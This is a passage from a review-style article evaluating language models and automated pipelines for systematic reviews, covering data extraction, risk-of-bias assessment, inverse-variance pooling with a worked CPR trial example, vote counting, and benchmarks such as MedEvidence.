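The rows come from different papers and measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Some published figures are too generous to be useful. A study of infectious-disease reviews reported 100% accuracy for OpenAI's o3, but Challener and O'Horo (2026), in *Comment on "Efficacy of a Large Language Model Data Extraction System"*, point out that the model read only the first 10,000 characters of each paper. It extracted only fields that an abstract would supply, such as theme, time and place, not effect estimates or patient numbers.

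Extraction by people is also unreliable, as the human row shows. To evaluate otto-SR, the researchers rechecked the original reviews' data without knowing which source each value came from, and used the result as a reference. Judged against this reference, the software did clearly better than the human extractors. However, the human extractors may have been less experienced than a Cochrane team.

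Only 3 of the 76 errors that Wang and colleagues found in TrialMind's results were fabrications. Another 36 were wrong values, 27 were cases where the system failed to extract anything, and 10 involved data missing from the document it had received, often because they were in an appendix. A typical wrong value comes from a paper that first gives the number of patients on a cell therapy and later reports the lung cancer patients separately. A review of lung cancer needs the second number, but the system may return the first.

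Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is "good enough"?*, likewise found that omission was the main weakness of Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok-3 and GPT-4o-mini on 58 full-text trials. What the models did extract was mostly right. Prompts that named the outcomes to look for in each medical field recovered up to 15% more. An empty cell is less dangerous than a plausible number in the wrong cell because it is much easier to notice.

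Xie and colleagues traced such a case through a review of clot removal after large strokes, which covered deaths within 90 days. In one trial, SELECT2, 68 of 177 patients who had the procedure and 71 of 171 who did not died in that period. OpenHands, a general-purpose coding agent, instead entered the deaths in hospital, 42 of 178 and 44 of 174. Both pairs of numbers are in the trial's paper and both give a risk ratio of about 0.93, so the pooled ratio would hardly reveal the mistake. But a table built on the hospital deaths would put the risk of death without the procedure at 25% instead of 42%.

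Running two models and comparing their answers helps. *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, a review article, reports about 80% accuracy for single models and 94% for the answers on which GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus agreed. As with screening, the 94% figure excludes cases where the models disagreed, which a person still has to settle.

### Judging how well researchers ran each study

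Most reviewers now rate randomised trials with RoB 2, the second version of Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool. It covers five domains: how patients were assigned to groups, departures from the planned treatment, missing data, how the outcome was measured, and selective reporting of results. The reviewer answers set questions in each domain, and a decision tree turns the answers into a rating of "low risk", "some concerns" or "high risk". The older version, RoB 1, has seven domains and looser rules.

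In *Large language models for risk-of-bias assessment in randomised clinical trials* (2026), Nyrhi, Ponkilainen and colleagues registered their plan in advance and had four models rate the risk of bias in 200 trials. Of these, 100 came from Cochrane reviews that used RoB 1 and 100 from meta-analyses in leading journals that used RoB 2. The researchers compared each model's ratings with the published human ones using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

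| Model (spring 2025) | Kappa, RoB 1 | Kappa, RoB 2 | High-risk trials caught, RoB 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 55% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 50% |
| Grok 3 | 0.28 | 0.09 | 20% |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 0.27 | 0.13 | 5% |

The models did little better than chance on RoB 2. They were too strict overall, usually finding at least some concerns, but they missed about half or more of the trials that reviewers had rated as high risk. Under GRADE, excess strictness lowers the certainty rating, which changes "probably" to "may" in the summary.

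Some of the disagreement between models and human reviewers comes from the reviewers. Nyrhi and colleagues note that trained people typically reach a kappa of only 0.15 to 0.20 with each other on RoB 2, so no model could agree closely with ratings that a second team would not reproduce. The models were also inconsistent. When a second researcher repeated the ratings, the kappa between a model's two attempts was between 0.34 and 0.52. The models failed to fetch public trial protocols even when they had found the registration number, but this explains little of the disagreement, because substituting the human rating for the affected domain left overall agreement about the same.

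Lai, Lin and Liu (2026), in *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, gave the model more help by rewriting the RoB 2 decision trees as rules in the prompt. They had OpenAI's o3-mini-high rate 29 trials from 11 Cochrane reviews, twice each. It matched the reviewers on 73.1% of domain ratings the first time and 75.9% the second, counting "some concerns" and "high risk" as one category.

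These figures are weaker than they look because the reviewers themselves gave a low rating in 114 of 145 cases. A program that always answered "low risk" would have scored 78.6%, higher than the model on both attempts, though it would have found no flaws. The model caught 19 of the 31 problems the first time and 17 the second, with 27 and 21 false alarms. In about three-quarters of the disagreements, the model had found the same facts as the reviewers but judged them differently, so better extraction alone would not have fixed most of them.

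otto-SR's reported agreement is surprisingly high compared with these results. A later abstract of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* gives a figure of 0.98 on RoB 2, measured with Gwet's AC2, which is more reliable than kappa when one rating dominates. The choice of statistic doesn't explain the gap, because Nyrhi and colleagues also calculated AC2 and got 0.17 to 0.45. Part of the gap probably comes from the reference ratings. The otto-SR team had the original reviewers' ratings rechecked before using them, so the software was no longer marked down for reviewers' mistakes. Still, 0.98 is far above the agreement people usually reach with one another, and it would be good to see another group reproduce it. According to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the developers had not released the system to the public as of 2026.

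A published paper does not always reveal a study's flaws. Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a large language model (ChatGPT) to assess risk of bias*, describe a study of the sedative dexmedetomidine in newborns. Two of the researchers asked an early version of ChatGPT to rate the study's risk of bias and got different answers, "low" and "unclear". Both ratings relied partly on the claim that staff had assigned the babies at random, which was false. A human reviewer noticed odd details and discovered the error by writing to the study's authors, a check that a model cannot make if it reads only the published text.

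### Letting code do the arithmetic

Language models make calculation mistakes, and staged systems can avoid many of them by having a program do the calculations. TrialMind writes a short Python program to convert each study's results into a common form, and human experts then pool them in R, a statistical language. *meta-pipe* (2026) uses Anthropic's Claude to screen studies and extract data, and standard R packages to pool the results. People approve the critical steps.

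Code can apply decision rules as well as do arithmetic. In the MetaRigor system, the model answers the RoB 2 questions and a program applies the decision rules. With this setup, the overall ratings matched the reference for 20 of 32 results, and the system caught 9 of 13 high-risk results. When Xie and colleagues let the model apply the rules itself, those counts fell to 6 and 2. The drop is large, although the sample is small.

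When a model uses a calculator, it is safer for the calculator to write its result straight into the table, because the model may not keep the answer. In one run, the model used a calculator eight times to judge whether a pooled result was too imprecise. The calculator was right every time, but the model replaced four of the answers with wrong ones in its final output. In one case, about patients returning to hospital after a stroke, it changed "serious" imprecision to "not serious" because the confidence interval excluded "no effect". It ignored the other half of the rule, which is whether the trials had enough patients.

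Grading the certainty of the evidence remains mostly a matter of judgement. MetaRigor lowered the rating by the same number of levels as the reference in 55 of 100 published analyses. In most of the others, a summary written from its table would express the wrong degree of certainty.

### Systems that run the whole chain

Several systems now cover most or all of the stages, and their developers have tested them against very different things.

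| System | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TrialMind (2025) | GPT-4 extraction plus human calculation, on five reviews | Eight judges preferred TrialMind's pooled evidence in 62.5% to 100% of comparisons |
| otto-SR (2025–2026) | 12 published Cochrane reviews | 114 eligible studies found, against 64 |
| AutoSynthesis (2026) | One published meta-analysis | 5 of its 7 studies found; pooled effect 0.143, against 0.020 |
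| meta-pipe (2026) | Nothing | No validation data |
| MetaRigor (2026) | Three other systems, on seven reviews, starting from extraction | 72% of the reference facts correct, against 61% for the next best |

The otto-SR exercise is the most ambitious. Cao reports that the system processed 146,276 records in two days, which he estimates at about 12 years of human work, and that its results made the pooled effect newly significant in two reviews and no longer significant in one. According to the later abstract, two people checked the system's screening and extraction before the researchers pooled anything, so the changed conclusions came from software and people together. The exercise also updated the reviews, so some of the extra studies may be newer than the original reviews.

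In *AutoSynthesis*, Taherinezhad, Maier and colleagues (2026) had their system produce a finished report from a one-sentence question. The question was whether messages written by language models persuade people better than those written by humans. This is not a medical question, but a clinical review would use the same method. The published meta-analysis found a difference of 0.020 standard deviations, which is practically zero. AutoSynthesis found 0.143, with a confidence interval from 0.059 to 0.226. The researchers call this close agreement because the gap is below 0.20, a tolerance used in earlier work.

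That standard is too loose here, since a program that always answered zero would also have passed. Readers would conclude from the human analysis that the two kinds of message work about equally well, but from the automated one that the models' messages work better. Most of the difference in included studies came from selection. The system never found one of the two missing studies and could not open the PDF of the other. It also added three studies. One was too new for the human review, one was a preprint from a site the reviewers had not searched, and one measured which messages people preferred, not which persuaded them.

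The test by Xie and colleagues shows more clearly why the stages matter, because every system used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Codex CLI, OpenAI's general coding agent, extracted most of the data correctly, almost as well as MetaRigor, but lost much of it when writing. Its finished manuscripts contained only 110 of 244 reference facts, while MetaRigor's contained 224. Xie and colleagues developed MetaRigor and designed the test, so the result probably favours their system somewhat.

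### How small errors add up

Suppose a review includes 10 studies, and the system extracts five fields from each, giving a table of 50 cells. The fields are the number of events and the number of patients in each of two groups, and the length of follow-up. If each cell has a 95% chance of being right and errors are independent, the chance that the whole table is right is 0.95^50, or about 8%. On average, two or three cells will be wrong. A 95% chance of a perfect table would require 99.9% accuracy per cell.

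Missing eligible studies during selection makes an accurate table even less likely. If search and screening together keep each eligible study with a probability of 90%, they keep all ten 35% of the time, and the chance of a table that is both complete and correct falls below 3%.

In practice, though, errors cluster, because a system that misreads a paper tends to get several of its numbers wrong at once. MetaRigor extracted 88.9% of individual numbers correctly. If its errors were independent, about 61% of results would have had every number correct, but 87% did. At that rate, ten results would all be correct about a quarter of the time, which is still poor but much better than the 1% expected with independent errors.

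Many wrong cells are also harmless, since one miscounted event in a large trial barely moves a pooled estimate, but others do harm. In the stroke review, meta-pipe entered 58 patients with a very poor outcome in the treated group of one trial instead of 36. The error carried through to the statistics and the written report, where nothing would make a reader suspect it.

With a table, someone can catch such an error before it gets that far. A checker can compare a cell containing 58 with the paper in a minute, especially if the system shows the passage it used, as TrialMind does. A sentence such as "the treatment probably reduces deaths" contains nothing specific to look up. In a trial by Wang and colleagues, two people extracted data from ten studies each, half of them from scratch and half by correcting TrialMind's output. Correcting took 63% less time and gave results that were 23.5% more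 accurate, but this is only an indication because there were just two participants.

Checking the cells of an extraction table cannot reveal a study that the search missed, because that study has no row. A correct table also does not guarantee a good summary. In one test of how models describe disagreement between studies, extracting the findings first did not help.

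## Combining results that point in different directions

Even with a correct table of study results, a system still has to combine ten or twenty results into one statement. Reviewers do this with a calculation that gives more weight to more precise studies. A language model working from text may instead note which studies reported a significant effect and go with the majority, which can lead to the opposite conclusion.

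### Three trials of chest compressions

When a person's heart stops outside a hospital, an ambulance dispatcher can talk a bystander through CPR (cardiopulmonary resuscitation) by telephone, asking for either chest compressions alone or compressions with pauses for rescue breaths. Three randomised trials compared these instructions, and none found a significant difference in how many patients survived to leave hospital. Cochrane's *Continuous chest compression versus interrupted chest compression for cardiopulmonary resuscitation* (2017) pooled the trials' 3,031 patients and found that 14% survived after compressions alone and 11.6% after compressions with breaths. The pooled difference was significant (risk ratio 1.21, confidence interval 1.01 to 1.46), and the reviewers rated the evidence as high-quality.

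*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2026) uses a question about survival to introduce MedEvidence, a benchmark of conclusions from Cochrane reviews. A model given three trials answered that survival did not differ, because all three had reported similar rates. It described the trials correctly but mistook three non-significant results for a finding of no difference.

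Recomputing the reviewers' answer requires the number of survivors in each group. *Push hard, push fast, if you're downtown* (Orkin, 2013) lists them for the Seattle trial and for the trial in Washington State and London. Its table gives 32 survivors among 240 patients in Seattle, but the number should be 35 to match both the 15% rate beside it and the totals for the three trials, 211 of 1,500 and 178 of 1,531. For the Swedish trial, the paper reports survival at 30 days rather than at discharge. Subtracting the other two trials from the totals leaves 54 of 282 and 44 of 297, so the discharge figures apparently cover fewer than half of the Swedish patients.

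| Trial | Survived, compressions alone | Survived, compressions and breaths | Risk ratio (95% interval) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seattle, 2000 | 35 of 240 | 29 of 278 | 1.40 (0.88 to 2.22) | 16% |
| Washington State and London, 2010 | 122 of 978 | 105 of 956 | 1.14 (0.89 to 1.45) | 58% |
| Sweden, 2010 | 54 of 282 | 44 of 297 | 1.29 (0.90 to 1.86) | 26% |
| Pooled | 211 of 1,500 | 178 of 1,531 | 1.22 (1.01 to 1.46) | 100% |

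### The pooling calculation

The last row comes from the standard method, inverse-variance pooling, which has four steps.

1. Take the natural logarithm of each trial's risk ratio. On this scale "no effect" is 0, and doubling a risk is as far from 0 as halving it. For Seattle, the risk ratio of 1.40 becomes 0.335.
2. Work out the variance of that logarithm, which measures how much chance could have moved it. With *a* events among *n* patients in one group and *c* events among *m* patients in the other, the variance is 1/*a* − 1/*n* + 1/*c* − 1/*m*. For Seattle it is 0.055.
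3. Give each trial a weight *w* of 1 divided by its variance. The weights are 18.1 for Seattle, 63.9 for Washington State and London, and 29.1 for Sweden.
4. Average the logarithms using these weights: Σ(*w* × log risk ratio) / Σ*w* = 0.195. The standard error of the average is 1/√Σ*w* = 0.095. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an interval from 0.009 to 0.381.

Converting 0.195 back from the log scale gives a risk ratio of 1.22, with an interval of 1.01 to 1.46. Cochrane reports 1.21, probably because it used the Mantel-Haenszel method, which weights the studies slightly differently and gives that figure from the same counts.

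The weights depend more on events than on patients. The Swedish trial has 30% as many patients as the trial in Washington State and London but gets 46% as much weight, because a larger share of its patients survived. The pooled result is significant because all three trials found effects in the same direction, so the average stays well above 0 while its standard error falls below 0.125, the smallest in any single trial.

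Reviewers also check the trials for heterogeneity. Cochran's Q is the weighted sum of the squared distances between each trial's result and the pooled result, Q = Σ*w* × (log risk ratio − pooled log risk ratio)². If every trial had the same true effect, Q would on average equal the number of trials minus one. I² is the share of Q above that number, (Q − (number of trials − 1)) / Q, or zero if that is negative. For the CPR trials, Q is 0.76, below the expected 2, so I² is 0%, which gives no sign that the trials disagree.

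Trials can also find effects in the same direction but of very different sizes. Two large trials of the oral cholera vaccine Shanchol found risk ratios of 0.24 (0.19 to 0.30) and 0.55 (0.41 to 0.74) after two years. Both results are significant and the vaccine clearly works, but the estimates differ by much more than chance would explain (Q is 19.9, where chance alone would give about 1, and I² is 95%). Reviewers often handle this with a random-effects model, which adds an estimate of the variance between trials to each trial's own variance before computing the weights. This moves the pooled risk ratio for Shanchol from 0.32 to 0.36 and widens the interval from 0.27–0.38 to 0.16–0.81. A summary that reported only "reduces cholera" would be correct but would omit how much the size of the effect varied between the trials.

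The formulas do not determine which trials belong together. Cochrane's CPR review includes a fourth trial, in which ambulance crews treated 23,711 patients. Survival to discharge was 9.0% with continuous compressions and 9.7% with pauses for breaths, the reverse of the bystander results. The reviewers kept this trial separate because the rescuers were professionals who gave breaths in both groups. Pooling all four trials would give this one about 85% of the weight and produce an overall risk ratio of about 0.97, with an I² of about 60%, according to a rough calculation that ignores the trial's allocation of patients in clusters. A program that pooled every trial in the review would therefore get the bystander question wrong even if its arithmetic were correct.

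The bystander result is also fragile, because a three-patient error in one cell is enough to remove its statistical significance. With the misprinted 32 survivors instead of 35, the pooled risk ratio is 1.20, with an interval from 0.99 to 1.44. *Interventions to improve cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a review of meta-analyses, notes that the lower limits for the few interventions that seem to raise survival are between 1.00 and 1.02, so the benefit may be negligible. The model's answer of "no difference" was still a poor reading of the trials, but the benchmark's answer of "higher" is much less certain than it sounds.

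### Counting significant results

Vote counting means tallying how many studies found a significant effect and going with the majority. It gives a trial of 50 patients the same weight as one of 5,000, and it counts each non-significant result as a vote against the treatment. Adding trials can make it less likely to detect a real benefit. A trial with 100 patients in each group has only about a 15% chance of detecting a fall in risk from 20% to 15%. The chance that most of three such trials detect it is 6%, and the chance that most of nine do is 0.6%. Pooling the nine trials detects the benefit about 80% of the time.

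Counting the direction of each result instead of the number of significant results avoids part of the problem, since all three CPR trials favoured compressions alone. But if the instruction made no difference, three trials would still all point the same way a quarter of the time by chance, and counting directions doesn't measure the size of the effect.

Other answers on MedEvidence show similar reasoning. One question asked whether cholinesterase inhibitors, a class of dementia drugs, improve cognition in patients with multiple sclerosis, as judged by doctors. One trial of the drug donepezil found a significant benefit (p = 0.036), and a larger one found a nonsignificant benefit (p = 0.097). The open-weight model DeepSeek R1 judged that the results conflicted and answered "uncertain effect". The two results are almost the same, at 2.1 and 1.7 standard errors from no effect. Combining them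 with equal weight gives a p-value of about 0.008, and the reviewers' pooled analysis found a significant benefit.

GPT-4.1 made a plainer mistake on a question about whether to restrict fluids during surgery or adjust them to the patient's circulation. Major complications occurred in 15% of the restricted group and 5% of the adjusted group in one trial, and in 8% and 2% in another. GPT-4.1 listed these figures, noted that none of the differences was significant, and concluded that the evidence "consistently" showed no difference. The reviewers had called the effect uncertain because the trials had flaws and too few events.

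### How often a study and its review disagree

Such mismatches are common in MS², where 53.8% of study findings matched their review's direction. DeYoung and colleagues' classifier labelled 60.7% of study findings and 57.0% of review findings "no change", 23.6% and 29.6% "increases", and 15.7% and 13.4% "decreases". With these proportions, pairing study and review labels at random would produce a match about 44% of the time. By this measure, one study's direction is a weak predictor of the review's conclusion.

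The real link is probably stronger than the measured one, because the software paired every intervention mentioned in a review with every outcome, including combinations that nobody had studied. Still, a small study labelled "no change" under a review labelled "increases" matches the pattern in the CPR trials, and averaging or counting the labels would not give the right answer.

### Changing the order and the mix of studies

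A summariser that weighs evidence should reach the same conclusion whatever order the trials come in, and a different conclusion if the trials that determined it are removed. *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?* tested for both properties on Cochrane reviews with statistical results. The paper fine-tuned several older summarisation models and prompted the June 2023 version of GPT-4. It then used RobotReviewer to classify whether each generated conclusion reported a significant effect, and compared that classification with the pooled p-value.

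RobotReviewer is a weak evaluator, since its labels matched the pooled result for only 68.6% of the conclusions that reviewers wrote. In one review of ibuprofen for children with migraine, the pooled effect was significant and the reviewers wrote that the drug "appears to improve pain freedom", but RobotReviewer labelled the sentence as reporting no significant difference. The cautious wording may have caused the error.

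Accuracy is also a poor guide here. Only about a third of the pooled results are significant, so a program that always output "no significant effect" would score between 65% and 69%. The F1 score is more informative. For each class, it combines the share of actual cases a model finds with the share of its predictions that are correct. The researchers averaged it over "significant" and "not significant", which would give the same program a score of about 0.4.

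| Summaries by | F1, all studies | Accuracy, all studies | F1, studies removed | Accuracy, studies removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane reviewers | 0.577 | 68.6% | – | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.628 | 64.0% | 0.511 | 53.0% |
| Pegasus | 0.568 | 71.4% | 0.452 | 68.0% |
| Flan-T5-Large | 0.556 | 69.2% | 0.435 | 69.3% |
| PRIMERA | 0.526 | 64.4% | 0.533 | 67.5% |
| PlanSum | 0.414 | 68.3% | 0.442 | 74.1% |

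GPT-4 scored higher than the human reviewers on F1, but this may only be because it states its conclusions in a form that RobotReviewer can easily parse. The researchers suggest its formulaic openings as one reason for the higher score.

One experiment tested the effect of study order by shuffling each review's studies 100 times, generating a conclusion for every ordering, and recording the share of conclusions that reported a significant effect. A model that ignored order would produce a share of 0% or 100% for each review. The older models' shares often fell in between, even for reviews whose pooled effect was significant, so the same evidence could lead to either conclusion depending on the order of the abstracts.

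GPT-4 and PlanSum varied least, but both results are less reassuring than they look. PlanSum scored almost the same as a program that always says "no significant effect", which would be perfectly stable. To save money, the researchers tested GPT-4 on only ten orderings of each of 100 reviews. If a verdict flips in 5% of orderings, ten tries will miss it 60% of the time. For all the models, some flips may also come from RobotReviewer reacting to small changes in wording. More recently, *When Text and Numbers Disagree* (Carletti, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on invented data and found that the models were generally more accurate when the correct source came last.

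To test how the models respond when the mix of studies changes, the researchers took 139 reviews with conflicting trials, ranked the trials by weighted effect size, and removed enough to flip the pooled result from significant to non-significant, or the reverse. F1 fell for 10 of the 14 models, and GPT-4's accuracy dropped to little better than a coin toss. The researchers could only speculate about why. The models may have memorised published conclusions that no longer fit the reduced set of studies, or the remaining studies may support a conclusion less clearly. Reviews with conflicting trials are presumably harder anyway, so part of the drop may not be due to the removals.

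The same paper also includes an experiment on film reviews, which are easier to interpret because critics say plainly whether they liked a film. With all the reviews included, the sentiment of GPT-4's summaries correlated at 0.90 with the share of positive reviews, compared with 0.84 for summaries by the website's staff. When the researchers deleted growing numbers of positive or negative reviews, GPT-4's correlation fell to 0.68. The models in general tended to jump between praise and dismissal and missed gradual shifts.

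The proposed remedy is to have a model write five different conclusions and keep one that agrees with the expected verdict. If none agrees, the system produces no summary. F1 rose from 0.568 to 0.633 for Pegasus and from 0.628 to 0.653 for GPT-4, but these scores exclude the reviews left without a summary, which were 36% for Pegasus and 45% for GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy on the reviews it summarized was no higher than before.

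The system's weakness is that it chooses the expected verdict by vote counting. RobotReviewer labels each study as significant or not, and the system takes the majority label. Given the three CPR trials, it would look for a summary that reports no effect and reject a correct one. Another version used the true pooled result instead. GPT-4 still abstained on 41% of reviews because none of its five conclusions, as RobotReviewer read them, matched that result. The fine-tuned models abstained on 12% to 25%.

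The selection step would make more sense in a staged system, where code has pooled the extracted numbers and can supply the verdict. Abstaining also has a practical advantage over a wrong summary, because a clinician will notice a missing summary.

### What MedEvidence found

Polzak and colleagues ask the model for a verdict directly instead of inferring one from prose. Three annotators turned statements from 100 Cochrane reviews into 284 questions, each asking how an outcome under one treatment compares with the same outcome under another. The model chooses one of five answers: higher, lower, no difference, uncertain effect or insufficient data. It receives the studies that the reviewers used for that conclusion, as full text where the licence allows and otherwise as abstracts. The annotators generally kept a question only if studies carrying at least 75% of the weight in the pooled analysis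 reported usable numbers, so a system that could pool results should usually have had the data it needed.

DeepSeek V3 scored highest of the 25 models at 62.4% (confidence interval 56% to 68%), followed by GPT-4.1 at 60.4%. Both scored below clinicians who answered a sample of the questions under time pressure. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones may well do better. The table shows five of the 25 models under three conditions.

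| Model | With the studies | With the studies shuffled | Without any studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 62.4% | 57.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on DeepSeek R1's output | 58.0% | 56.4% | 39.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 56.4% | 54.8% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 52.8% | 50.0% | 38.8% |
| Llama 3.0 70B | 36.8% | 35.6% | 11.6% |

The models clearly used the studies, whereas some models in the MedMeta benchmark scored almost as well when given only a title. Shuffling lowered every score slightly, but the drops were within the margin of error. This is consistent with the shuffling experiment on Cochrane conclusions, because a model can change many individual answers while its average score stays about the same.

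The models got the largest share of questions right when the correct answer was "higher" or "lower". They did somewhat worse on "no difference" and "insufficient data", and by far the worst on "uncertain effect", which they seldom chose. The better models mostly confused "uncertain effect" with "no difference", much as the MS² system did when reviewers had called the evidence insufficient.

In one case, the evidence was a single trial that compared daily testing with ten days at home for pupils who had been in contact with someone with COVID-19. The reviewers called the effect on infections uncertain because test results were missing for many staff and the confidence interval was wide. None of the models answered correctly. DeepSeek V3, which had the full paper, answered "no difference" based on a figure for symptomatic infections, although the question covered all infections.

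DeepSeek V3 did better on a trial of feeding checks in 87 premature babies, in which two babies in one group and none in the other developed a serious bowel disease. It was the only model to choose "uncertain effect", and its explanation was that there were too few cases to settle the question.

Like the models, the annotators who wrote the answer key treated "no significant difference" as "no difference", so a model that counts votes will often be marked right on those questions. For example, three trials of closing a small hole in the heart to prevent strokes found no significant benefit in their main analyses (p = 0.37, 0.34 and 0.08), and most models answered "no difference", which matched the key. The annotators also labelled both "reduces" and "may reduce" as "lower", so the benchmark does not test whether a model conveys the certainty of a finding.

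Accuracy was generally lower on longer inputs. As a group, models with 70 to 72 billion parameters scored below 50% when the studies exceeded about 11,000 tokens, largely because of the medically fine-tuned models. Models with over 100 billion parameters held up better. The number of studies made no clear difference. Some of the best models did better with full text than with abstracts alone, including DeepSeek R1, which gained 4.8 points. Many of the weakest did worse with full text, and one medical model scored 24.8 points higher when given only abstracts.

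Within a model family, performance improved a great deal from 7 to 70 billion parameters but little beyond that. Models trained to reason at length did not consistently outperform the others. DeepSeek R1 scored lower than DeepSeek V3, but a version of Llama 3.3 trained on R1's output scored higher than the original Llama 3.3.

Fine-tuning on medical text never improved accuracy and usually lowered it. Some of that loss came from formatting. The scoring program marked an answer correct only if it exactly matched one of the five options, and the medical models often broke this format. OpenBioLLM 8B never produced a valid answer, and HuatuoGPT-o1 produced one less than 60% of the time. Even DeepSeek V3 lost a point on a question about newborn deaths because it put its correct answer in bold. Formatting does not account for all the errors, since on average only 58% of the valid answers were right.

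Asking the models to be more critical did not fix the problem. In a second set-up, the models were prompted to summarise every study with its design, population and a grade of evidence, and then to answer from those summaries. The weakest models improved, but DeepSeek V3's score fell by nearly 20 points. Like GPT-3 in the two-step experiment by Shaib and colleagues, it may have left out figures it needed when it condensed the studies.

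### Accuracy when the sources agree

DeepSeek V3 answered 92% of questions correctly when every study, taken alone, supported the reviewers' answer, but 41% when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models struggle to weigh conflicting evidence.

Part of this trend comes from the method, because DeepSeek V3 also measured the agreement. The researchers gave it one study at a time and counted the study as agreeing if DeepSeek V3 then chose the reviewers' answer. When a question has only one study, full agreement means that DeepSeek V3 already answered correctly from the same text, so it would be expected to do so again. For questions with several studies, the measure depends on both whether the studies conflict and how easily DeepSeek V3 can read each one. Other models show the same trend, which is better evidence, but they probably find many of the same texts difficult.

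To check the measure, two clinicians each judged 50 questions, using one study per question. They agreed with DeepSeek V3 on whether the study supported the review 74% of the time, so the measure has some validity. The 41% are cases where DeepSeek V3 reached the reviewers' answer from all the studies together but not from any single study. It may have combined the evidence correctly in some of these cases and simply answered differently the second time in others.

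Accuracy also rose with the GRADE certainty ratings, which the reviewers had assigned without using any of the models. But the models are least accurate when the correct answer is "uncertain effect", and that answer is concentrated among questions with poor evidence. Some of the trend would therefore appear even if study quality had no effect on the models' answers. Conflict between studies also cannot explain all the errors, because no model reached 60% accuracy on questions with only one study.

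## Reporting disagreement in words

A pooled estimate gives the trials' combined result, but doesn't show which trials disagreed or why. When reviewers cannot pool the results, the wording has to convey the whole result. Campbell, McKenzie and colleagues (2020), in *Synthesis without meta-analysis (SWiM) in systematic reviews*, estimate that this happens in 32% of reviews of health interventions, usually because the studies were too different or reported their results incompletely.

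### What reviewers should report

Campbell and colleagues had found that reviews without pooling often gave no method for reaching their conclusions and no clear link between the study data and the text. With a panel of experienced reviewers, they drew up SWiM, a checklist of nine items. They intend it for reporting and warn against using it as a manual for the synthesis itself. It is still the best available human standard for a prose summary of studies that disagree, and it asks reviewers to give:

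- the studies behind each finding, with the number of patients and the main features of each study;
- the rule for giving some studies priority, such as randomised design or low risk of bias, preferably fixed in advance;
- any condition that may explain why results differ, and whether the reviewers had planned to look for it;
- the certainty of the finding.

The wording must also match what the method can show. Campbell and colleagues pair each method with the question it answers.

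| Method | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Pooling the effect estimates | How large is the effect on average? |
| Giving the range and middle of the estimates | How much do the observed effects vary? |
| Combining p-values | Is there an effect in at least one study? |
| Counting the direction of each result | Is there any evidence of an effect? |

A model that summarises ten abstracts by counting how many favour the drug can at best show whether there is evidence of an effect. The count gives it no basis for writing that the drug lowers the risk by a fifth.

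The trials of chest compressions from the previous section show the difference between poor and good wording. Three trials with bystanders favoured compressions alone, and a much larger trial with ambulance crews leaned the other way. A poor summary might read:

> Some studies of chest compressions without pauses for breaths suggest better survival, and others do not. More research is needed.

Each sentence is defensible, but a reader learns nothing about who the studies apply to or how large they were. The opposite mistake would be to write that compressions alone improve survival, which ignores the ambulance trial. A good summary takes more words:

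> When a dispatcher coaches a bystander by telephone, chest compressions alone save slightly more patients than compressions with pauses for rescue breaths (14% against 11.6% survived; three randomised trials, 3,031 patients; high-quality evidence, although the confidence interval only just excludes no effect). In a trial of 23,711 patients treated by ambulance crews, 9.0% survived with continuous compressions and 9.7% with pauses for breaths, a difference that could be due to chance. The crews gave breaths to both groups, so this trial did not test compressions alone. The benefit found with bystanders may not apply to trained crews.

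The phrase "could be due to chance" is based on a rough calculation that assumes groups of equal size and ignores the trial's allocation of patients in clusters. The 95% interval runs from 1.4 percentage points fewer survivors to practically no difference. The last sentence uses "may" because, as Campbell and colleagues point out, informal attempts to explain why studies differ are rarely definitive.

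### Four states of evidence

To write a summary like this, a system must recognise the kind of disagreement between the studies. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) defines four states that a set of abstracts can be in.

| Evidence state | Meaning | Example | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compatible | The findings agree or complement each other | Interferon treatment is associated with a low white-cell count, and adding the compound matrine reduces that risk | Combines the two findings |
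| Apparent conflict | The findings look opposed, but the study conditions explain the difference | Oxidised LDL cholesterol makes muscle cells from human arteries release more of the protein cytochrome c, while a study of immune cells points the other way | Gives the finding for the cell type in the question |
| Substantive conflict | The findings are opposed, and the abstracts do not explain why | Some rat studies find that the heart hormone ANP stimulates the kidney enzyme renin, others that it inhibits it | Chooses one conclusion (here, inhibition) and mentions the opposing findings as limitations |
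| Insufficient evidence | The abstracts do not establish the relationship in question | The question is how sodium affects the hormone prolactin, but the abstracts cover how prolactin affects sodium | States that the link is not established and what is missing |

The disagreement between the compression trials is an apparent conflict, because differences in who gave the treatment and whether both groups received breaths plausibly explain the differing results. Under this scheme, differences in method alone do not count as an explanation. If a randomised trial and an observational study disagree about the same patients and outcome, the conflict is substantive, and the writer is expected to prefer the stronger design.

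Other researchers divide the problem differently. *BioDivergence* (2026) sorts pairs of claims into six classes, to keep controversial and underspecified cases separate, and uses 13 more categories to describe why two claims diverge. The researchers acknowledge that its labels are less reliable than those in benchmarks built by experts. BioConflict, a smaller benchmark by Kirubakaran and Gagnier (2026), follows the order in which a person might work. According to Zhang, Ma and colleagues, it uses 250 pairs of papers to test whether a model detects a contradiction, extracts the study conditions that could explain it, and writes a consensus.

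### What eight models did with conflicting abstracts

Zhang, Ma and colleagues built their benchmark from a database of relations that software had extracted from PubMed abstracts. They looked for pairs, such as a drug and a gene, with at least two papers reporting a positive relation and two a negative one. An agent running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash read the abstracts, assigned an evidence state and drafted candidate answers. Two specialists checked 5,000 of the results, and a language model filtered those both approved. This left 3,602 questions, each with two to four abstracts.

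Most of the questions come from laboratory biology, and only 578 pair a disease with a drug. The results are therefore indirect evidence about summaries of clinical trials, although both tasks require some of the same skills.

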